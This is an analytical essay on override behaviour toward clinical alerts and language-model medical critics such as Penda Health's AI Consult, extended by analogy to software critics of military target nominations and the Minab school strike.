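Tiering depends on severity labels, and the companies that supply them disagree. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* checked the same 130 prescriptions in several databases. One found 766 interactions and rated 343 of them (44.8%) as major. Another found 1,172 but rated only 64 (5.5%) as major. A hospital that made every major interaction a hard stop would block orders more than five times as often with the first database as with the second.

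*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* cites a study that found no correlation between an alert's severity label and how many clinicians thought the hospital could safely turn it off.

One reply is that hospitals don't need agreement on every drug pair. A hard stop requires wide agreement because it takes the decision away from the prescriber, but few combinations should almost never be used. A hospital can begin with those that its specialists and pharmacists want to prevent and its database also rates as severe. Disagreement about the hundreds of pairs of middling severity then affects only whether a doctor sees a pop-up box or an icon.

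It may be better to sort alerts by what the clinician should do. In the database that rated 343 interactions as major, the advice was to avoid the combination in only 30 of its 766 cases and to monitor the patient in 508. Even a very dangerous interaction can be manageable with a blood test, and then the right response is a button that orders the test, not a hard stop. The Dutch panel came close to this approach by considering whether doctors needed to do anything beyond routine care.

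A label for a pair of drugs cannot show how much the danger depends on the patient. The Bayview researchers also cite a study of restricting QT interval alerts to drugs that clearly lengthen the interval. The remaining alerts would have been no more accurate, and they would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of the dangerous heart rhythm. In this case, only tailoring the alerts to the patient could have helped.

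Tailoring alerts to the patient requires data that may be missing. For example, software might flag drugs that lengthen the QT interval only when the patient's last ECG showed a long QT interval. If the patient has no ECG, the software can either give no alert and risk missing a danger, or give one that will usually be false. A sensible compromise is to display a prompt to order an ECG, though that adds another message.

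### Fear of switching an alert off

Hospitals worry about the legal consequences if they disable an alert and a patient then suffers the harm it warned about. The worry is understandable, because there is a dated, signed record of the hospital's decision to disable the alert. If the hospital leaves the alert on and a doctor dismisses it along with fifty others that day, the record shows that the doctor dismissed it.

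Ridgely and Greenberg's search turned up few lawsuits over drug interactions, and they thought excessive warnings might themselves create liability. Neither point guarantees that a hospital would win a case, but a hospital can strengthen its position by recording why it removed an alert, who agreed, and what the review of past alerts found. At Bayview, a medication safety team proposed the change after examining which drugs were triggering alerts, and the drug policy committee approved it.

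Many hospitals will prefer to demote an alert rather than delete it, because that feels safer. The Shanghai reminders suggest that a demoted alert may protect almost no patients. If physicians act on 1% of such alerts, the alerts mainly protect the hospital, which can say it warned the doctor.

### How the top tier fills up

The highest severity tier is useful only while most of its alerts belong in it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination, a newer anticoagulant tablet with an injected anticoagulant. The software searched too wide a period for the second drug, so it presumably flagged many patients who were only switching from one to the other. It also ignored patient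 details such as the QT interval.

Software can also hide differences in severity. Bayview's database had a "contraindicated" level above "severe", but the hospital's record system merged the two, so the most dangerous drug pairs looked the same as severe ones.

The people who write alerts also have a reason to move their own rule into a higher tier. Suppose the top tier produces 40 alerts a month, 20 of them relevant, and clinicians heed these alerts about as often as they are relevant. Ten departments each have a rule in the bottom tier, where clinicians heed almost no alerts. Each rule produces 30 alerts a month, three of them relevant.

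| | No rule promoted | One department promotes its rule | All ten promote theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the top tier | 40 | 70 | 340 |
| Share that are relevant | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| Relevant alerts heeded, original rules | 10 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Relevant alerts heeded, promoted rules | 0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Relevant alerts heeded in total | 10 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The first department goes from no heeded alerts to one a month, so it benefits from the promotion. The loss of 3.4 falls on everyone else's alerts. Each later department also gains by promoting its own alert, and none gains by reversing its promotion alone. If the top tier consists of hard stops, clinicians can't ignore the extra alerts, so the harm is delayed treatment instead.

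Someone therefore has to be able to refuse to move an alert into the top tier and to retire alerts that are no longer worth keeping. A hospital could limit the number of rules in the top tier, so that adding one means removing another. It could also give every rule an owner and let the rule expire on a set date unless the owner renews it. The hospital should use chart reviews rather than override rates to decide which rules to remove.

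Each year, a pharmacist could review the 20 rules that produce the most alerts. This would cover much of the burden, because a few rules usually account for a large share of the alerts, as they did at the teaching hospital and the Mayo Clinic. Reviewing every drug pair may take more time than a small hospital can spare. Fierce Healthcare describes a study in which 158,794 interaction alerts over six months came from 4,077 different drug pairs. At ten minutes a pair, one review of that list would take about 680 hours.

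Reviewing only the rules that fire most often would miss rules that should fire but don't, like the one for mometasone in Shanghai. Finding that fault took pharmacists who understood both the drug and the software.

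## Critics built on machine learning and language models

Most prescribing alerts use only a few coded facts, such as two drug names or one blood result. Newer critics compare an order with millions of past prescriptions, or read the clinician's notes along with the order. If clinicians override alerts mainly because the alerts take no account of the patient, we would expect them to heed these critics much more often.

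### Orders that look unusual

The earliest of these systems mostly used outlier detection. The software learns from past records which drugs doctors give to which patients, and raises an alert when an order doesn't fit the pattern. *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019) describes the use of one such product, MedAware, for 16 months on a hospital ward that already had ordinary alerts. MedAware raised alerts on only 0.4% of orders. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to a change in later orders.

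That is about twice the usual acceptance rate for interaction alerts. But even if every change followed a useful alert, staff changed nothing after almost half of the alerts they called useful. Some of those patients may have needed only closer monitoring. Timing may also have mattered, because 60% of the alerts appeared after the ward had dispensed the drug, when the patient's condition changed.

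*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2019) tested MedAware on old outpatient records. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would have missed, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample valid. No clinician saw the alerts while prescribing, so the study can't show whether anyone would have heeded them.

A low alert volume can also mean that the software misses many errors. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2025. Among systems that detect outliers, the share of alerts that were correct often exceeded 75%, but nobody had systematically measured the share of errors that the systems caught. Outlier detection is also inherently prone to missing errors that most doctors make, because the software learns what is normal from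 what doctors do.

A more recent system, MedGuard, checks whether each drug has a matching diagnosis, using patterns from 1.3 billion Taiwanese prescriptions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed 44 physicians at a Taiwanese hospital through 2023. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGuard. The software raised alerts on 2.28% of prescriptions, and physicians accepted 56.55% of them. Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% over the year, but new departments kept joining, so the fall may not be due to alert fatigue.

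Here, a physician "accepted" an alert by picking from its list of diagnoses that would justify the drug. This was useful if the physician had forgotten to record a diagnosis such as high blood pressure. But a physician who had prescribed a drug without good reason could also clear the alert by adding a diagnosis, and the patient would still get the drug.

### A critic that clinicians had to ask

The fullest evidence on a critic that reads the whole case comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern under supervision for a year. Penda's critic, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

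In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to get comments on the case so far, much as users of Miller's ATTENDING submitted a plan for discussion. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case seemed familiar, though a second opinion may help most when that impression is wrong. Obong'o and colleagues advise designers to look for alternatives to a critic that waits for a request, because overconfident clinicians will not ask.

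Clinicians often left the record unchanged even when they had asked for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 62% the clinician did not change the record in response. Some of this was probably sensible, because the reviewers had no safety concern about 63% of the original notes. But they did have concerns about 547 notes, and judged that the tool had reduced the risk in only 118 consultations.

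The reviewers also found harmful advice in 115 responses, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted 67 of these recommendations (58%) at least in part. Follow-up found no injuries, but it is worrying that clinicians accepted harmful suggestions more often than they revised their own risky notes. One possible reason is that adding a suggested drug is easier than reversing a decision already made.

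### How the background version works

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a check that runs by itself. The records software sends the visit so far to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on. The instructions to the model include Kenyan guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what the clinician then sees:

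- Green is a tick, meaning no concern.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert is therefore a soft stop, and the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field gives the clinician a chance to change the plan before explaining it, but the model then has to evaluate unfinished work.

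This caused a loop of pop-ups in testing. Suppose a clinician is halfway through the notes when a red alert appears about an earlier step. The clinician acknowledges it, and the software treats that click as leaving the notes. It sends the half-written notes to the model, which flags them as incomplete with another red alert. Engineers fixed the loop by no longer running the check when a clinician acknowledges an alert. Each alert might have been justified by the text the model received, so testing the model's accuracy on finished cases would not have revealed the fault.

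Penda set the alert threshold mainly by rewriting the model's instructions. It added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would always produce a red alert. It also made the model more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because acting on all of those alerts would have required clinicians to document visits very differently. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children. These alerts were accurate but useless at Penda, which does not routinely take children's blood pressure.

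When many clinicians began using the tool at once, responses slowed so much that feedback arrived after they had made their decisions. Penda reworked the software until the average response took less than three seconds. It also decided against slower models that reason at length, because it judged that timely advice would do more good than slightly better advice. The green tick saves time too, because without it clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.

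### Red alerts that stayed red

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording every alert but showing none. Penda could therefore measure in both groups the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate.

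At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many problems in place as those who could not, even though Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good.

Some clinicians had not really ignored the alerts. In the first month the software did not display red alerts reliably, and some clinicians wrote up their visits after the patient had already gone to collect the drugs. Penda's safety reports include the death of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. (A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the software had recorded several red alerts that it did not show.)

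From March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to use the alerts:

- It named a respected clinician at each clinic as a "peer champion", who gave colleagues weekly coaching.
- Teams discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write up each visit as it happened, so that the alerts came in time.
- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers, which surprised many of them.

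The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Coaching and feedback probably explain much of the drop, but Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable, and no group used the improved software without the coaching. The campaign also did not work equally well for everyone. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving at least some visits in red to leaving almost none, while the highest rates rose again towards the end.

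Shadow mode also shows how easily a study can overstate the effect of alerts. In the comparison group, where clinicians saw no warnings, the first check was red in 45% to 50% of visits, but only about 40% ended in red. Some of the alerts must have cleared as clinicians filled in the rest of the record. A study with no shadow group would have counted those alerts as heeded.

### Fewer errors or fuller notes

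To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In the first month the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. This is consistent with the alerts having done little until Penda acted, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

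The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. When errors are this common, an alert is much more likely to be right than in ordinary prescribing, where most orders are safe, but the tool can also miss many errors. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick.

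Both the raters and the model judged written records. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by writing a fuller note, and Penda was ranking clinicians by how many they cleared. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. History-taking errors, which depend most on what the clinician writes down, fell by 32%, more than any other kind.

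Better notes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups, because the raters also found fewer wrong drugs in the group with the tool. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and hardly changed without it, though clinicians may partly have learned how to write notes that the software would not flag. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the same kind of records, it found a larger reduction in treatment errors (about 22%) than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have been adapting their notes to a language model's standards.

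OpenAI had a clear interest in a good result. It makes the model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much that interest could have affected the error counts, but neither solves the problem that the raters were judging documents.

About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, avoiding one treatment error took roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time, although that time also prevented other kinds of error.

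### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

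Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others. Neither result is good evidence of benefit or harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths might take more than 100,000 patients.

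Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Yet the trial found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it measured, such as choosing the right antibiotic or diagnosing high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, but the results are also consistent with the tool improving the notes more than the care.

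The trial may understate what the tool can do. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool and learned from it. It also added no incentives to act on the alerts. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, which could mean clinicians spent less time on the alerts than they had during the campaign.

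### Who was right when clinicians and the critic disagreed

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

Whether this is better than ordinary prescribing alerts depends on how one counts partial responses. Clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the red alerts, compared with about 20% of drug interaction alerts, but they fully followed only about 20% of the red alerts. A red alert may recommend several things, so a clinician who partly followed it could have corrected the main error or only a trivial one.

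The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses not clinically justified. Taken alone, this could mean that clinicians were wrong to follow the alerts or wrong to ignore them. The trial's flow diagram settles the question:

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel found the response justified | Panel found it not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
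| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In nearly all the unjustified responses (701 of 716), clinicians failed to follow the advice in full. When clinicians rejected an alert outright, the panel agreed only 8% of the time. In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, reviewers agreed with 96% of the overrides.

The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. The same physicians rated both the advice and the response, and someone who has just approved advice will find it hard to excuse a clinician for ignoring it. A clinician might also have known, without writing it down, that a patient could not afford a test or had already refused it. But even if the panel was wrong about half of the outright rejections it criticised, clinicians still rejected more than 100 sound alerts in every 1,000.

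Clinicians rejected 17 of the 42 alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (40%) and 206 of the 918 that it considered sound (22%). They followed the other 25 bad alerts at least partly, which is about the same proportion as in the earlier safety review. The higher rejection rate for bad alerts suggests some judgement, but clinicians were far from reliable with either kind.

These results make it hard to blame overrides entirely on irrelevant alerts. The alerts at Penda drew on the whole written record, and most of them were sound, but clinicians often left the problem in place. A newer model might catch more errors and give clearer reasons, but only 42 of these 1,000 alerts were bad, and clinicians did not fully follow hundreds of the good ones. Penda's campaign had more effect on the unresolved alerts than the alerts alone, although it isn't known how long such an effect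 lasts once the coaching stops. Elsewhere, adoption in one emergency department declined steadily over four weeks, according to *Nature Medicine*'s summary of *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*.

### Training a critic on its overrides

A hospital could retrain the critic on cases where clinicians disagree with it, instead of coaching the clinicians. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), by Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude, proposes treating each override as a sign that a clinician preferred one action to another. AI companies already train language models on human preferences in much the same way. The proposal concerns software that recommends treatments, but the same method could teach a critic when to object.

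The proposal divides overrides into five types according to their cause:

| Cause of the override | Example | What the software should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has said they don't take their tablets, but the record doesn't show it | To collect that information |
| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because of a blood result | That the advice was wrong for this patient |
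| Workflow | There is no time to discuss the change at this visit | Nothing about the advice |
| Local protocol | The clinic requires a specialist's approval | The clinic's rules |
| Capability | A nurse has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | That the clinician needs support |

Only an override based on clinical judgement is direct evidence against the advice. The log doesn't show whether an override was based on judgement, so the software has to infer this from patterns across many clinicians.

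The danger that most concerns Singh and colleagues is *suppression bias*, in which the software stops giving correct advice because too few clinicians feel able to follow it. Their remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians. In simplified form, the model assumes that

chance that a clinician prefers action A to the advice = σ(β × (value of A − value of the advice))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how much a clinician's choice reveals about the better action. Ordinary preference training uses the same β for everyone. Singh and colleagues set β = β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1.

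Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation because they lack experience (κ = 0.2), and the other 15, who are experienced (κ = 0.9), accept it. With equal weights, the count is 35 to 15 against the recommendation. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, each inexperienced clinician has a weight of 0.28 and each experienced one 0.91. If these weights worked like votes, the count would be 13.7 to 9.8 in favour, and the software would keep making the recommendation.

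The difficulty is estimating κ. The method rates clinicians as more capable when the current model predicts their choices well. A clinician who is right when the model is wrong could therefore look incompetent, and the software would give less weight to the person best placed to correct it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular, and propose rejecting any trained model whose preferred actions go with worse outcomes for patients. That check needs reliable data on outcomes and a way to separate the effect of a decision from the effect of the patient's underlying illness, which few studies of prescribing alerts have had. Singh and colleagues have not yet published results showing that the method works.

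A critic that has learned to suppress an alert also stops collecting evidence that suppressing it was wrong. Suppose software raises 100 alerts a month about one kind of error, 60 of them correct, and clinicians override 90% of both the correct and the incorrect alerts. They correct six errors and miss 54. If the software learns from the overrides and drops the alert, clinicians miss all 60. But the overrides and complaints disappear, so the hospital's usual measures improve. Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem".

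The harm from training software on overrides depends on how often the users are right. At Seoul, this training would mostly have taught the software to drop irrelevant alerts, though it would also have treated 15 relevant ones as mistakes. At Penda, the panel thought clinicians were wrong in 214 of the 232 cases where they rejected an alert outright, so more than nine in ten of those training examples would have been wrong. A hospital can't tell from the override rate how often its users are right, so it needs reviewers to judge a sample of the overrides before the software learns from them.

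It also needs to keep checking the alerts that the software has dropped. Singh and colleagues recommend showing some of them again from time to time and checking the cases where the software gives no alert against clinical guidelines. Penda's shadow mode offers a less disruptive way to do part of this. An older version of the critic could keep running with its output hidden from users, and reviewers could read a sample of the cases it objected to and the new version did not.

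## Whether a critic of target nominations would be overridden too

A target nomination is a proposal, from a person or a machine, to attack a particular person, object or place. A *targeting critic* is software that checks the nomination and raises objections before anyone decides to attack. Like a prescribing alert, an objection would reach people who have nearly decided and want to move on.

### What the critic would check

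Four checks seem the most useful:

| Check | What triggers an objection | Data the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stale intelligence | Nobody has confirmed the site's use for years, or newer images look different | The date and source of each fact, recent images |
| Protected site | A school, hospital or similar place is at or near the target | The no-strike list, maps, local sources |
| Weak identification | The evidence that this is the right person, vehicle or building is thin or contradictory | Sensor data, original messages, tracking history |
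| Expected civilian harm | The estimate of civilian deaths is above the operation's limit, or conditions have changed since someone made it | The estimate, weapon effects, recent signs of people nearby |

The first check can be as crude as a drug interaction alert if it only compares a date with a limit. Comparing old and new images is harder, but it shows the operator what has changed.

The objection could go to several people. In the US military's Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, software classifies objects and recommends ways to strike them. According to Vision of Humanity, an officer then authorises the strike or forwards the target for further approval. The analyst who prepared the nomination could correct an old record most easily but may have no power to hold the strike, while a commander can hold it but may know little about the record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI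 — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers look over US targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare satellite images if they notice something odd. Sending an automatic objection to these reviewers would be useful because it would not depend on them noticing a problem first.

### From proposals to working software

CNA, a US research organisation, has proposed parts of such a critic for years. Its *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm EXSUM* (2021) suggested software that compares the images behind a civilian-harm estimate with newer ones, because a few extra vehicles beside a building may mean people have arrived. Another proposed alert would warn operators when the vehicle they are tracking is no longer the one they started with. CNA's *EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES AND CIVILIAN HARM MITIGATION* sorted more than 2,000 real incidents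 into 12 pathways to harm. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggested that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, could look for signs of risk to civilians.

Palantir has built something close to the protected-site check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the company's Collateral Concern Check, which makes operators search the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the global No Strike List, but the customer chooses the radius, what other data to search and the number of checks. A related tool looks for civilians in sources such as videos and social media posts, and lets the user confirm or reject each detection. Maven also has a passive display, a map that outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according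 to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

The closest thing to a full targeting critic came in 2026, after a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that Palantir, the Pentagon's Maven office and US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It can't remove a target or correct the military's main database.

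None of these accounts reports how often operators act on an objection, or compares decisions made with and without an objection. A military could have run such a trial and kept the results secret. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, gives a simpler reason for the lack of evidence: militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

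*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm to civilians. This finding is a reason to doubt general claims about precision, but we can learn little from the experiments about a critic, whose job is to object to targets.

### The warnings before the Minab strike

The best evidence on how commanders treat software warnings comes from Minab. A missile hit a girls' elementary school there on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

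The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that a playground and sports markings had also been visible for years. The US target database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

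CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese-language report by 袁 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, relays more of CNN's account. Both of the military's target databases clearly showed that the records needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the mobile ones that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The data on many lower-priority sites, including the one at Minab, remained out of date.

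This override was disastrously wrong. But one case can't establish an override rate, and this one became public because of how it ended. Nobody has published how many warnings there were, how many led staff to update a record, or how many strikes went ahead on old data and hit the intended military target.

The reports also leave unclear what the commanders overrode. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated alerts inside the software used to develop targets, while Common Dreams describes messages to senior officials about the intelligence behind the target list. If commanders dismissed a separate alert for each site, they acted like a doctor clicking through pop-ups. If they made a single policy decision to waive the update for a whole class of targets, rewording or recolouring the alerts would have made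 little difference.

The warning was also much less specific than it could have been, since it concerned the age of a record and presumably applied to many sites that were still military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted the changes at Minab in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school had its own website. Military experts told Semafor that a site identified as a school would have come off the list. Commanders therefore set aside a general warning about old data, and we don't know what they would have done with specific evidence, such as a recent photograph of a playground.

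### The argument from prescribing

With so little direct evidence, the case for expecting overrides depends on an analogy with prescribing. It has five premises:

1. Real errors are rare among nominations, so most objections will be false.
2. Operators bear the cost of heeding an objection, while other people bear the harm of ignoring one.
3. Operators rarely learn that an override was wrong.
4. There are many nominations and little time.
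5. Overriding is easy and carries no penalty.

The conclusion is that operators will dismiss most objections, including many correct ones. The first premise mainly supports the claim that they will dismiss most objections, and dismissing a false objection is not a failure. The other four premises are needed to explain why operators would also dismiss correct objections.

### Rare errors and false objections

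Suppose a headquarters handles 200 nominations a day, and its critic objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. The share of its objections that are correct depends heavily on how many nominations are flawed.

| Per day | 5% of nominations flawed | 1% of nominations flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed nominations | 10 | 2 |
| Correct objections | 8 | 1.6 |
| False objections | 19 | 19.8 |
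| Share of objections that are correct | 30% | 7.5% |
| Flawed nominations with no objection | 2 | 0.4 |

If 5% of nominations are flawed, 8 of the critic's 27 objections are right, a much higher share than for most prescribing alerts. If 1% are flawed, about 1.6 of 21 are right, almost the same share as in the Seoul emergency department.

At the lower rate, there are 60 flawed nominations in a 30-day month. The critic objects to 48 of them and misses 12. If operators override 90% of the correct objections, about 43 of those 48 go ahead. With the 12 it missed, that makes about 55. A critic that objected to all 60 would reduce the total only to 54, because operators would override most of the extra objections too. If operators heeded half of the original critic's correct objections, the total would fall to 36.

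Even at the lower share of correct objections, it can be worth acting on all 21. They meet the threshold given earlier for heeding an alert if a missed error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless delay. A missed error can kill dozens of people, whereas re-checking a fixed building may take an analyst an hour. The case for re-checking is less clear for a missile launcher that could move and fire during that hour.

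Nobody has published the share of US nominations that are flawed. It can't be calculated from CNA's count of 2,000 incidents of harm without the number of nominations behind them. Earlier review should keep the share low, and Semafor notes that military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list. But formal vetting of a target's intelligence is optional, according to The Decoder, and it is unclear whether it took place before the strikes on Iran. If a headquarters skips vetting to save time, more of the nominations that reach the critic will be flawed, and more of the critic's objections will be right.

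Flaws may also be concentrated in one part of the list, which is the most serious problem for the first premise. Suppose that 8 of the day's 10 flawed nominations are among 30 whose intelligence is more than five years old. A critic that examined only those 30 in detail would raise about nine objections, 74% of them correct. But it would let through 3.6 flawed nominations a day instead of 2.

The first premise also depends on what counts as a correct objection. The objection "This record is ten years old" may be true of half the list but matter for only a handful of sites, much like the potassium warnings at Erlangen. An operator who sees it a hundred times will probably learn to ignore it. An objection that a wall now divides the site would be rarer and harder to dismiss.

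### Who pays for a delay

Heeding an objection burdens the person who receives it, while ignoring it can harm someone else, and the distance between the two people is greater in targeting than in prescribing. A doctor meets the patient and wants the treatment to work, while the civilians near a target are strangers to the operator and cannot complain beforehand.

袁 reports that Pentagon leaders also kept pressing junior officers for targets for weeks after the war in Iran began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Staff under such leaders have a reason to dislike objections, because every nomination they send back lowers the number of targets.

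But heeding an objection can also harm other people. David Deptula, a retired general who led US air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made the US pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result, which is impossible to know. An operator who worries about letting a real target go may be thinking of soldiers' lives as well as their own workload.

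People also sometimes accept that risk. The same article quotes Houston Cantwell, a former F-16 pilot who saw an American convoy come under fire in an Afghan town in 2010. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings the shots were coming from, but he and another pilot held back because civilians were nearby. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. The pilots could see the town and judge that the convoy was not suffering losses, whereas someone approving the two-hundredth nomination of the day from a screen has less information to judge by.

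Commanders may also face inquiries and lost public support after an error. That should encourage them to heed objections, but these consequences are uncertain and may come months later, while the demand for more targets is immediate.

### Whether operators learn of their mistakes

The US military should learn of its mistakes more reliably than doctors do, because it routinely assesses the damage from its strikes in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. According to Cohen, the first two stages took less than a week after the Minab strike and indicated that the US had hit the school.

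Cohen's sources say that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though other commanders were still launching strikes. A US official disputed the implied criticism and said that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. That may justify the missing assessment, but it doesn't explain how the people approving the next day's targets were supposed to learn from the mistake.

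Leaders may also not want to know, and people who tell them may risk their jobs in a way that few hospital pharmacists reviewing overrides do. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the director of the agency that wrote it later lost his job.

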